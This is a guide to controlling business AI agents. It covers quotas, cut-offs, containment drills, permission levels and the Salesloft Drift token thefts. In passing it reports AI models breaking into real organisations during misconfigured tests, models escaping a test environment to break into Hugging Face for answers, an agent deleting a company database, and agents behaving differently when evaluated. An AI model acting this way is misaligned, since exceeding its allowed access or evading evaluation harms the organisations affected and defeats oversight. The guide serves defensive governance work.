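exposure = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent reads 50 customer records a second. An alarm goes off after five minutes, the person on duty takes five more to decide to stop the agent, and the CRM takes another five to start rejecting its token. In those 15 minutes, the agent reads 45,000 records (50 × 900 seconds).

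A quota limits the damage by capping how much the agent can do in a given time. With a quota of 500 records an hour, the agent reads 500 records in the first ten seconds and no more during the incident. Without a quota, the company would have to detect the problem, decide what to do and cut off access within those ten seconds to get the same result. No support desk can do that, so the limit has to be automatic.

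Time to detect is usually the least certain of the three, and it can be very long. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, with the earliest cases in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the break-in.

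The formula also assumes steady, repeated actions, so it is little help with an agent that can delete a whole database with one command, as at PocketOS. The company needs to block or delay that kind of action, since even a quota of one would allow the deletion.

### Setting quotas and automatic cut-offs

Normal use is the best guide to a quota. If the parcel agent opens about 400 customer records in an eight-hour day, an average of 50 an hour, a limit of 100 an hour leaves room for a busy morning. The owner can raise it for the Christmas rush.

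Several details decide whether the quota works:

- It should count records and not requests, because a single request may return thousands of records.
- It should cover any 60 minutes. If the count restarts on the hour, an agent with a limit of 500 can read 500 records at 2.59 pm and another 500 at 3.01.
- The business system should enforce it where possible, so that it also limits a thief with a stolen token.
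- All copies of the agent, and its sub-agents, should share one count.

An hourly limit alone does little against theft that continues for days. At 500 records an hour, a thief who goes unnoticed for 12 days can take 144,000. Adding a limit of 600 a day would reduce that to 7,200. Reaching either limit should also suspend the agent and alert someone, since otherwise the theft can resume when the limit resets.

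Other events can trigger a suspension, such as a run of refused calls, a tool that isn't in the agent's registry entry, or any attempt to open a decoy customer record that no real task would need. The automatic response should be easy for staff to reverse, such as blocking the agent at the gateway rather than deleting its account.

A stranger who learns what triggers an automatic cut-off could send the parcel agent hostile emails just to shut down customer support. The shop therefore needs staff who can answer the inbox by hand for a day. Microsoft warns that disabling agents may also make products that depend on them fail, sometimes quietly, so the owner should keep a list of those products.

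Built-in cut-offs may not cover the connections that most need them. Microsoft can automatically block a software identity that reaches a chosen level of risk, but this feature excludes third-party services and applications used by several organisations. Many vendors' connectors run this way. Microsoft's detection of risky agents is also new, and in July 2026 Datadog Security Labs couldn't tell whether it was fully switched on.

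### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The largest well-documented theft through an agent's connections happened without the agent misbehaving. Drift is an AI agent that chats with potential customers on companies' websites, and its owner, Salesloft, held tokens for those companies' other systems. Thieves stole the tokens and used them directly. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave Google's account of the thefts, and CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft later published how the thieves got in, which The Record and CyberScoop covered.

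| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account, copies code and adds a guest user |
| Date not given | The intruder enters Drift's cloud environment and takes customers' tokens |
| 8 August | The first known thefts from customers' Salesforce records |
| 9 August | The thieves use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
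| 18 August | The last thefts in the period Google identified |
| 19 August | Salesloft issues its first alert |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes its findings, when Salesloft still believes only customers connected to Salesforce are affected |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of email tokens, and says it has revoked them and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace |

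Google said the attacks stopped once Salesloft and Salesforce revoked access. By then, 12 days had passed since the first known theft. Detection took about 11 of those days, and the companies acted within roughly a day of the first alert. Revoking access in a few seconds instead of an hour would have made almost no difference.

Quotas might have helped much more. The thieves first counted the accounts, users and support cases in a customer's system, then exported them in bulk. One of the queries that Larsen and colleagues published could return up to 10,000 cases at once. A chat agent that normally looks up one visitor at a time doesn't need that many, and a limit of 100 records an hour would have blocked the query and raised an alarm on the first day. However, some customers may not have been able to set such a limit on Drift's account in Salesforce.

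The second error was that the revocation on 20 August covered only the tokens the thieves were known to have used. The email tokens came to light more than a week later. The only email access Google found was on 9 August, so the delay may have done no further harm, but nobody could have known that on the 20th. When a vendor loses some of a customer's credentials, the customer should revoke every credential the vendor holds for it. Google gave the same advice on 28 August.

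Customers also couldn't rely on being told they were affected. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notice but investigated anyway and found one email account exposed through Drift's email connection.

Even after the tokens were revoked, customers had to search the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems and replace any they found, because the thieves had already searched for them. Support tickets also contained secrets belonging to the customers' own customers, and most of the companies then warned the people affected, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. The thieves had deleted some traces of their queries, but Salesforce's logs survived, so companies could work out what had been stolen.

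### What staff can restore

Staff can restore a deleted order from a good copy, but if a customer's address has leaked, they can only warn the customer. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of it but doesn't undo what the thief has already done. Staff can cancel a queued message, but once it has gone out they can only send a correction. If the damage involves a payment, the finance team should phone the bank before it investigates.

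Under the GDPR, an organisation that leaks personal data generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop will need to say whose data leaked, so someone should start checking the logs while others are still revoking tokens.

Recovering deleted data depends on having a working backup. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, about a month before its premiere. After investigating, TV4 blamed human error and said no AI was involved. Its programme director said that a backup had failed but the raw footage had survived, so the editors could cut the season again for a launch in 2027 (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported in October 2026 that an AI agent deleted the edit.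 Its sources said the production company had let the agent into the server and that several hundred days of work had been lost (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

The case is therefore poor evidence about agents, but it shows why backups matter. A working copy of the edit would have saved the premiere, regardless of who deleted the original. The surviving footage made recovery possible but didn't preserve the editors' work. A company that keeps its original invoices but loses a year of matched and corrected accounts would be in the same position.

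A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't damage it, and the agent at PocketOS could. Neither the agent's account nor any credential it could find should allow it to change or delete backups. It is safest to keep them under a separate account, with a setting that prevents anyone from deleting them for a fixed period. A folder that automatically mirrors the original is no substitute, because it also mirrors deletions.

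The company should also keep backups for longer than it might take to notice a fault. If an agent has been writing wrong delivery addresses into the CRM for six weeks, 30 days of backups will contain only the wrong addresses for the earliest orders. Before restarting the agent, staff should also remove the hostile email or CRM note that caused the trouble. Otherwise they may restore it from the backup, and the agent will read it again.

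### A containment drill

Documentation gives only a rough idea of how long a shutdown will take. In Insinuator's tests, Microsoft Graph took a few seconds to cut off access in one run and several minutes in another after the same kind of event. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes an older test in which access continued although Microsoft's documentation said it should have ended. Finding out how long a shutdown takes requires stopping an agent on purpose and timing it.

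For the drill, the shop gives a test agent the same kind of account, tokens and connections as the parcel agent, but lets it reach only invented customers. The test agent has one scheduled job and one sub-agent. Someone copies its access token to a second computer to simulate a theft.

1. Without warning the person on duty, the organiser has the test agent read records as fast as it can.
2. The organiser notes when the automatic limit stops it, when the alert arrives and when the person on duty blocks it.
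3. The administrator works through the rest of the shutdown steps.
4. The second computer keeps trying the copied token on every system and records the last call that succeeds.
5. The organiser deletes some of the invented customers, and the administrator restores them from the backup.

The shop should set the pass marks beforehand, based on how much harm it could accept. For the parcel agent, they might be:

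| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Records read before the automatic limit stops the agent | 100 or fewer |
| Alert reaches the person on duty | Within 1 minute of the limit |
| Person on duty blocks the agent | Within 5 minutes of the alert |
| Every system refuses the copied token | Within 15 minutes of revocation |
| Scheduled jobs and sub-agents still active | None over the next 24 hours |
| Deleted records restored | Within 4 hours, with at most a day's changes missing |

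The shop should repeat the token test several times, run the whole drill again at a weekend, and go by the slowest result. It should also repeat the drill whenever it adds a system or changes a vendor.

A system that accepts tokens until they expire will probably fail the fourth test. If the CRM takes 90 minutes to refuse the copied token, the shop can ask for shorter-lived tokens or work out whether the quota makes the delay tolerable. If the CRM itself enforces a quota of 100 records in any hour, a thief could read at most 200 records in those 90 minutes. If only the gateway enforces it, the thief could read 270,000 at 50 records a second.

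## Deciding on the connection and cutting permissions when a condition is unmet

A containment drill measures the shutdown time on the shop's own systems, which a supplier's questionnaire cannot do. The other four conditions need the same kind of evidence before anyone approves a connection. The person deciding usually gets a signed statement instead, such as "the agent follows least privilege". The signer may believe it and still be wrong. Someone at PocketOS could have signed such a statement in good faith, since by Crane's account nobody there knew that the token for web domains could also delete storage.

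### What to ask for instead of a signature

The best way to show that a condition is met is to attempt something that should be impossible. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends attempting disallowed actions before deploying OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The shop can ask for one or two such attempts per condition, using test accounts and invented customers.

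| Condition | Demonstration | Result that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity | Disable the agent's account, then try to connect an agent that isn't in the registry | Something else stops working, or the unregistered agent gets in |
| Bounded delegation | With a grant for one customer and $100, request $101, another customer's order, and a draft after the grant has ended | Any of the three goes through |
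| Enforcement outside the model | Send a forbidden call to the gateway by hand, then try to reach each business system directly | A system carries out the call |
| Approval of selected actions | Approve a payment, then change one digit of the account number; also slip some false requests into the reviewers' queue | The payment goes out, or reviewers approve more false requests than the company's limit |
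| Fast containment | Run an unannounced drill with a copied token | The token still works after the time limit |

The tester sends the forbidden call by hand because a well-behaved model might decline to make it, which would leave the gateway untested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. The gateway's comparison of $101 with a $100 limit gives the same result whether or not anyone is testing it.

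Limits on reading take more work to test, because an answer can reveal a record without quoting it. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company. The testers logged in as seven users with access to different parts of the business and asked indirect questions about the parts each user couldn't access. A user limited to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct instructions to see whether it would fill in the missing pieces.

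Demonstrations go out of date. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed set of controls for company agents, includes quarterly shutdown drills with timing records. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* also calls for quarterly tests of containment.

### What a clean run of tests shows

A gateway that compares two amounts gives the same result every time, so testing each edge case once is enough. An agent's matching of invoices to orders varies from run to run, so only repeated trials can measure how often it picks the wrong order.

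Suppose the agent handles 300 test invoices without a mistake. Its error rate may still be above zero, since an agent that fails once in 500 tries would get through 300 cleanly more often than not. If every trial has the same chance *p* of failing and no trial affects another, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

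(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

An agent that fails more than 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time, so 300 clean trials give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same limit.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
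| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the team needs to run 300 new trials, not just the failed case, before it can claim 300 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to differ from one another. If the team tests ten hostile emails 30 times each, and each email gives the same result every time, the 300 trials provide no more information than ten. After ten trials without a failure, a failure rate of 26% is still plausible. For this reason, IMDA recommends varied test data as well as repeated runs.

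The assumption of independence does not hold for attacks. A test set samples the situations its designers thought of, whereas an attacker looks for one where the agent fails, changes the wording after each refusal and reuses whatever works. Even an attacker who learned nothing between attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 tries at 1% each. The 1% figure is therefore a fair guide to honest mistakes but underestimates the risk from attacks. The shop should assume that hostile text will eventually fool the model, and test what the agent could then do.

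### Six permission levels and the caps on them

The person deciding has to turn these results into a permission level. The levels and caps below are examples, not a published standard, so a company may have good reasons to set different ones.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example with suppliers' invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because there is no connection | Staff handle invoices themselves |
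| 1 | Work on copied or synthetic data | Match invented invoices to invented orders |
| 2 | Read a narrow set of live records | List open invoices that don't match their orders |
| 3 | Prepare drafts for a person to send or save | Draft a question to a supplier |
| 4 | Make capped changes that staff can reverse | Put up to 20 invoices an hour on hold |
| 5 | Take consequential actions with approval | Pay an invoice after a person approves it |

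Each unmet condition sets a cap:

| Unmet condition | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|
| Distinct identity | 1 |
| Bounded delegation (a narrow grant) | 1 |
| Enforcement outside the model | 2 |
| Fast containment | 2 |
| Approval of selected actions | 4 |

The rule is then:

level granted = the lowest of the level requested and the caps for all unmet conditions

The lowest cap applies because one control can't make up for the lack of another. For example, clear approval screens don't help staff revoke a token. A condition that nobody has tested counts as unmet. The resulting level is a maximum, so the shop might keep an agent at level 2 for payroll even if all five conditions hold.

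An agent without its own identity is limited to level 1, where it works on copied data and needs no live account. To read live data, it would have to use someone else's account, which staff can't limit or close for the agent alone. An agent without a narrow grant is also limited to level 1, because level 2 means reading a few specified records. An agent with a token for every mailbox isn't at level 2, even if it has been instructed to read only a few messages.

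Even at Level 1, a copy of real customer data can leak like the original, so synthetic data is safer. The test environment must also be closed off. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models had to solve a set of hacking problems. The models got out of the test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and few business agents would try anything similar, but an agent could find a password left in a test environment without any hacking skill.

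Without outside enforcement, a narrow read-only token still limits the agent, because the business system refuses everything else. Once the agent can write, the model alone must check the recipient, amount and record on each call. A permission to save drafts may also allow sending them, in which case only the agent's instructions keep it at level 3. Even at level 2, the agent must have no way to send out what it reads.

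Slow containment matters less when an agent can only read a narrow set of records, because it can expose no more than those records, and the shop can count them beforehand. But changes accumulate until the agent is stopped. An agent that makes one every ten seconds makes 360 in an hour, and staff may act on some of them before anyone corrects them. This cap is the most debatable of the five, since a draft does no harm until someone uses it. A company whose systems have a separate permission for drafts could reasonably allow level 3.

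If the approval process is unsound, level 4 is still possible because software can enforce the limits on small, reversible changes. Only level 5 depends on a person judging each action before it happens.

### How published schemes compare

Several published schemes also widen an agent's access in steps, but most rely more on its past performance.

| Scheme | Levels | What earns more access | What reduces it |
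|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) | Four, from "Intern" (read-only) to "Principal" (autonomous within its domain) | Time, accuracy, security tests, business value, a clean record and sign-off | Any significant incident at the top level |
| Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission* | Five, from single tasks on request to delegated authority | A review of risk, reversibility and oversight | A change in operating conditions |
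| *Soei* (2026), for coding agents | Five, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended | Specified evidence for each level | Automatic demotion when results worsen |
| *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) | Four for each skill, from observing to acting alone | A low rate of human corrections, plus authorisation | Human intervention when exceptions arise |

The Cloud Security Alliance sets the most specific thresholds. Before an agent may act without approval, it must spend at least two weeks reading and four weeks making recommendations, and people must accept more than 95% of those recommendations. To reach the top level, it needs another eight weeks and more than 99% accuracy. The number of weeks is little use without the number of decisions. An agent that makes 20 decisions a week makes 160 in eight weeks, and even if all of them are right, its true error rate could plausibly be 1.9%. The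 acceptance rate also depends on how carefully people review, and the testers who used Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The Alliance's scheme also leaves its adversarial tests until an agent is about to reach the top level, but an "Intern" that reads customers' email is already exposed to hostile text. The scheme rates reading as the lowest risk, with damage limited to disclosure, wrong analysis or wasted resources, but disclosure is the main danger for a store of customer data. The Cloud Security Alliance has nevertheless built the scheme into its wider guidance, according to *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

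Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work for ExxonMobil's technology company, separate what an agent can do from what the company allows it to do. One of their deployed agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone, but a bad repair could corrupt other systems, so a person supervises it and approves consequential steps. Another helps engineers who deal with about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo installing wrongly sized equipment in a well. The company sets each agent's permitted autonomy one level below its capability and can lower it again without reassessing the model. They report no figures on accidents or errors avoided.

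Sorting actions by reversibility can miss harm that remains after an action is undone. In an example from IMDA, the automation company Dayos lets an agent close about 60% of its internal IT requests with no engineer involved. Engineers approve the agent's fixes for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible and automates them once the person asking confirms. But that person may be an intruder, who could read everything in the account before staff change the password back.

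The caps depend on controls because an agent's good record on ordinary days doesn't show that someone could stop it when something goes wrong. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, gives a similar rule that autonomy should increase only when controls become stronger. Past performance is still useful for deciding whether to use the level that the controls permit.

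### An accounts-payable agent that asks for level 5

The shop's finance director wants an accounts-payable agent to pay suppliers' invoices after a person approves them, which is level 5. The agent has its own account and a narrow grant, and the gateway blocks every forbidden call the tester sends.

The other two demonstrations fail. The tester approves a $4,000 payment to an invented supplier and then changes the account number. The payment goes to the new account because the approval records only the invoice number. In the containment drill, the finance system keeps accepting the copied token for an hour after an administrator revokes it.

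The unsound approval caps the agent at 4 and the slow revocation caps it at 2. The lowest of 5, 4 and 2 is 2, so the agent may read open invoices, orders and delivery records and list any that don't match. Finance staff still make every payment, but they no longer have to search for discrepancies.

| Repair | Lowest of | Level granted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4 and 2 | 2 |
| Tie approvals to the payment details | 5 and 2 | 2 |
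| Speed up revocation | 5 and 4 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

Fixing the approvals alone wouldn't allow the agent to do anything more, though the director might want to start there because that fault sent money to the wrong account. Faster revocation would let the agent put invoices on hold or assign them to a budget. The agent still couldn't change a supplier's bank details, because the next payment would make that change hard to reverse.

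If the finance system's supplier can't speed up revocation, a quota may be enough. For example, the finance system itself might limit the agent to 20 changes in any 60 minutes. If staff need ten minutes to notice a fault before the hour's delay begins, the agent could make at most 40 bad changes in those 70 minutes. If the shop can reverse 40 changes in a morning, it could treat containment as good enough for level 4. A quota of 20 payments would not limit the damage in the same way, because a single payment might be for $48,200.

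To repair the approvals, the shop has to tie each one to the supplier, invoice, amount and full account number. The tester then changes each detail in turn and confirms that the payment stops. The agent gets level 5 only once it passes those tests, even if the supplier has already announced a fix.

### When to decide again

A test result applies to the setup that was tested. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes call for a new review, including changes in the model, tools, business setting, performance and law. It suggests a light review for small changes to instructions and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. The shop can save work by noting what each piece of evidence depends on.

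| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent makes few mistakes | Repeated trials on ordinary and hostile cases |
| New tool | The agent can't send out what it reads | The risk grade, the grant, and tests of the tools together |
| New data source | Strangers can't write to what the agent reads | The risk grade and tests of data access |
| New owner | Someone answers alerts and refuses unsuitable requests | The owner's acceptance and a containment drill |
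| Failed control | The condition is met | That condition's demonstration |

When a control fails, the agent's access level drops immediately, before anyone investigates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. *CAGE-1* (2026), a method for evaluating company agents, says an agent without clear authority or complete records should refuse the action, narrow it or refer it to a person.

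A new model needs different treatment because the gateway, the quota and the revocation process still work. The shop can keep the old model until the new one passes its trials. If the supplier has already switched models, the shop can restrict the agent to drafts in the meantime. The shop will notice the switch only if someone compares the model in use with the registry entry.

New tools are easier to detect. *The CASE Framework* proposes that the software that releases new versions of an agent first check each version's tools and permissions. A developer who added an email tool would then need approval before the new version could run.

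### Authority that shrinks when its evidence lapses

People forget to repeat reviews. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes ACCA, a design in which software adjusts an agent's authority whenever the evidence supporting that authority changes.

It separates two questions about each piece of evidence. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, and applicable if the conditions it assumed still hold. A test report on last month's model may be perfectly valid and say nothing about this month's. Evidence counts only if it is both:

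usable evidence = valid and applicable now

ACCA then works through five steps.

1. A monitor reports a change, such as a new model or an unusual market.
2. The software finds the evidence that relied on the old conditions and checks whether it is still usable.
3. It works out which claims still have support, for example that the agent can trade safely on its own.
4. The company's policy turns the supported claims into permissions, which never exceed the agent's authority ceiling.
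5. If the permissions have changed, a counter called the authority epoch goes up by one.

The counter prevents queued actions from going through on an outdated approval. Suppose the gateway approves an order when the counter is at 41, and the order joins a queue. The market then becomes unstable, the agent's limit falls and the counter moves to 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, it still carries the number 41, so the enforcement point rejects it as stale. The agent can request approval again, but under the new limit.

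Shajari tested the design on an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker. The agent's ceiling was $30,000 an order, but policy initially limited its live orders to $10,000.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| A different model replaced the tested one | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market moved outside the tested conditions | The limit fell to $1,000 and live trading ended; both returned to normal when the market did |
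| Same kind of change, with a policy that tolerated more risk | The limit was $5,000 and live trading continued |
| Someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing |
| Someone tried to use an approval from before a change | The gateway rejected it and made no calls to the broker |

In the market test, the agent, its tools and its login stayed the same, and the old evidence was still valid. A review limited to changes in the agent would have missed the problem. The two policies also show that evidence alone can't determine the level, because somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept.

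Shajari wrote the design, the software and the test cases, so the results show only that the program behaves as intended in situations Shajari chose. The tester presented the old approval directly to the gateway, so the test left out the queue delay that is the main reason for the counter. A real bank or broker wouldn't check the counter, so if the agent's authority shrinks just after the gateway has sent a payment, the payment still goes through.

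Unnoticed changes are a bigger problem. Shajari fed each change into the software, so the test didn't measure how many changes a real monitor would miss. If the supplier replaces the model without telling anyone, the counter doesn't move and the old permissions stay in force. Valid, applicable evidence can also be misleading if the agent behaves better in tests than at work, and the design doesn't yet handle this. An attacker might also fake warning signs to repeatedly reduce the agent's authority, which would stop legitimate work.

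Shajari also did not compare ACCA with a well-built alternative, such as short-lived tokens combined with a list of changes that trigger a review. The shop could set that up now and would probably get much of the benefit, as long as the gateway also rechecks permissions just before a queued payment goes out.

### Exceptions

Sometimes a company will want to go above a cap. IMDA accepts that some risk always remains after safeguards, and says the organisation has to decide whether it can tolerate that risk. An exception should record that decision, one person's name and an end date.

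Suppose the finance director wants the accounts-payable agent at level 4 for the year-end rush, before anyone has fixed the slow revocation. The record might read as follows.

| Entry | Year-end exception |
|---|---|
| Unmet condition | Fast containment: revocation takes an hour |
| Level | 4 instead of 2 |
| Extra safeguards | At most 10 changes an hour; runs only while finance staff are at work |
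| Owner | Finance director |
| End | 6 pm on 31 December |
| Afterwards | Returns to level 2 automatically |

The owner of an exception should be someone who would have to answer for a loss, not the project manager whose deadline prompted the request. The end date should be set in the software as well as written in the record, so that access ends even if a busy team forgets to withdraw it. If the owner asks for an extension, someone more senior should decide after reviewing what the agent did during the exception and why the unmet condition wasn't fixed on time.

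It makes sense to refuse exceptions to the requirements for a separate agent identity and narrow permissions, because the safeguards in the table work only if the shop can tell the agent's changes from everyone else's and limit them separately.

*The CASE Framework* proposes a broader limit, in which each expansion of autonomy has to fit within a budget of rule violations. An agent that has used up its budget gets no more autonomy, however strong the argument for it. This is meant to prevent what the paper calls "autonomy granted by memo", though someone still has to set the budget.

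### Staff who go round the gate

Strict approval requirements can backfire. If the finance team waits three months for an answer, someone may connect a ready-made agent using their own login. The company then has an agent with an employee's full access, no registry entry and no quota, which is worse than the connection it was slow to approve. Ariel Fogel, who co-led a June report for the software-security group OWASP, told a conference that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

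The objection applies most strongly to slow decisions. A company can keep its caps and still decide quickly if it reserves long reviews for the connections that need them. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, does this by sorting agents into five levels of agency, according to IMDA. Agents at the lower levels go through a light process, those at the middle levels need an impact assessment, and those at the highest may need a review by the company's system architects. MSD is also building enforcement outside the model before it allows agents at the higher levels.

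GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave its developers two coding agents in October 2025, before it had finished the controls for wider use. It limited the agents to lower-risk systems and blocked connections to outside tools. This let developers start using the agents while GovTech built central logging and tested a safe way to add tools. GovTech later dropped a requirement for complicated software on each developer's machine, and let developers use sandboxes where agents could run some commands without asking each time. Both changes made the approved setup easier to use, so developers had less reason to avoid it.

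Limits don't always make an agent less useful. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a business system in live use where tighter limits on an agent's actions improved both safety and results. This evidence comes from one system and was reported by the people who designed its limits. In the AgentDyn tests of open-ended work, by contrast, Progent's rules stopped most tasks. An agent that matches invoices will lose little from strict limits, but a research assistant may lose a lot, giving its users more reason to use another tool.

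Unrestricted agents also save less time than they seem to. *The Integrator Advantage* lists "botsitting", the hidden time people spend correcting an agent, as a risk. A finance team comparing an approved agent with an unapproved one should count that time too.

A workable arrangement would be for the shop to offer level 1 on the same day, with invented data and no committee, and to decide on level 2 within a week for common jobs that already have a template. When the shop refuses a request, it should name the unmet condition and the level the team would get by meeting it, so that the team has a reason to fix the problem rather than look for a way around the process. The shop also has to block unregistered agents, because some teams won't use the approval process even if it is quick.

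The shop can check whether the gate is too slow by counting the unapproved agents that try to connect each month and asking the people who set them up what they needed. If most wanted to read a few invoices, the shop should speed up level 2. If most wanted to make payments without approval, the gate is working as intended.
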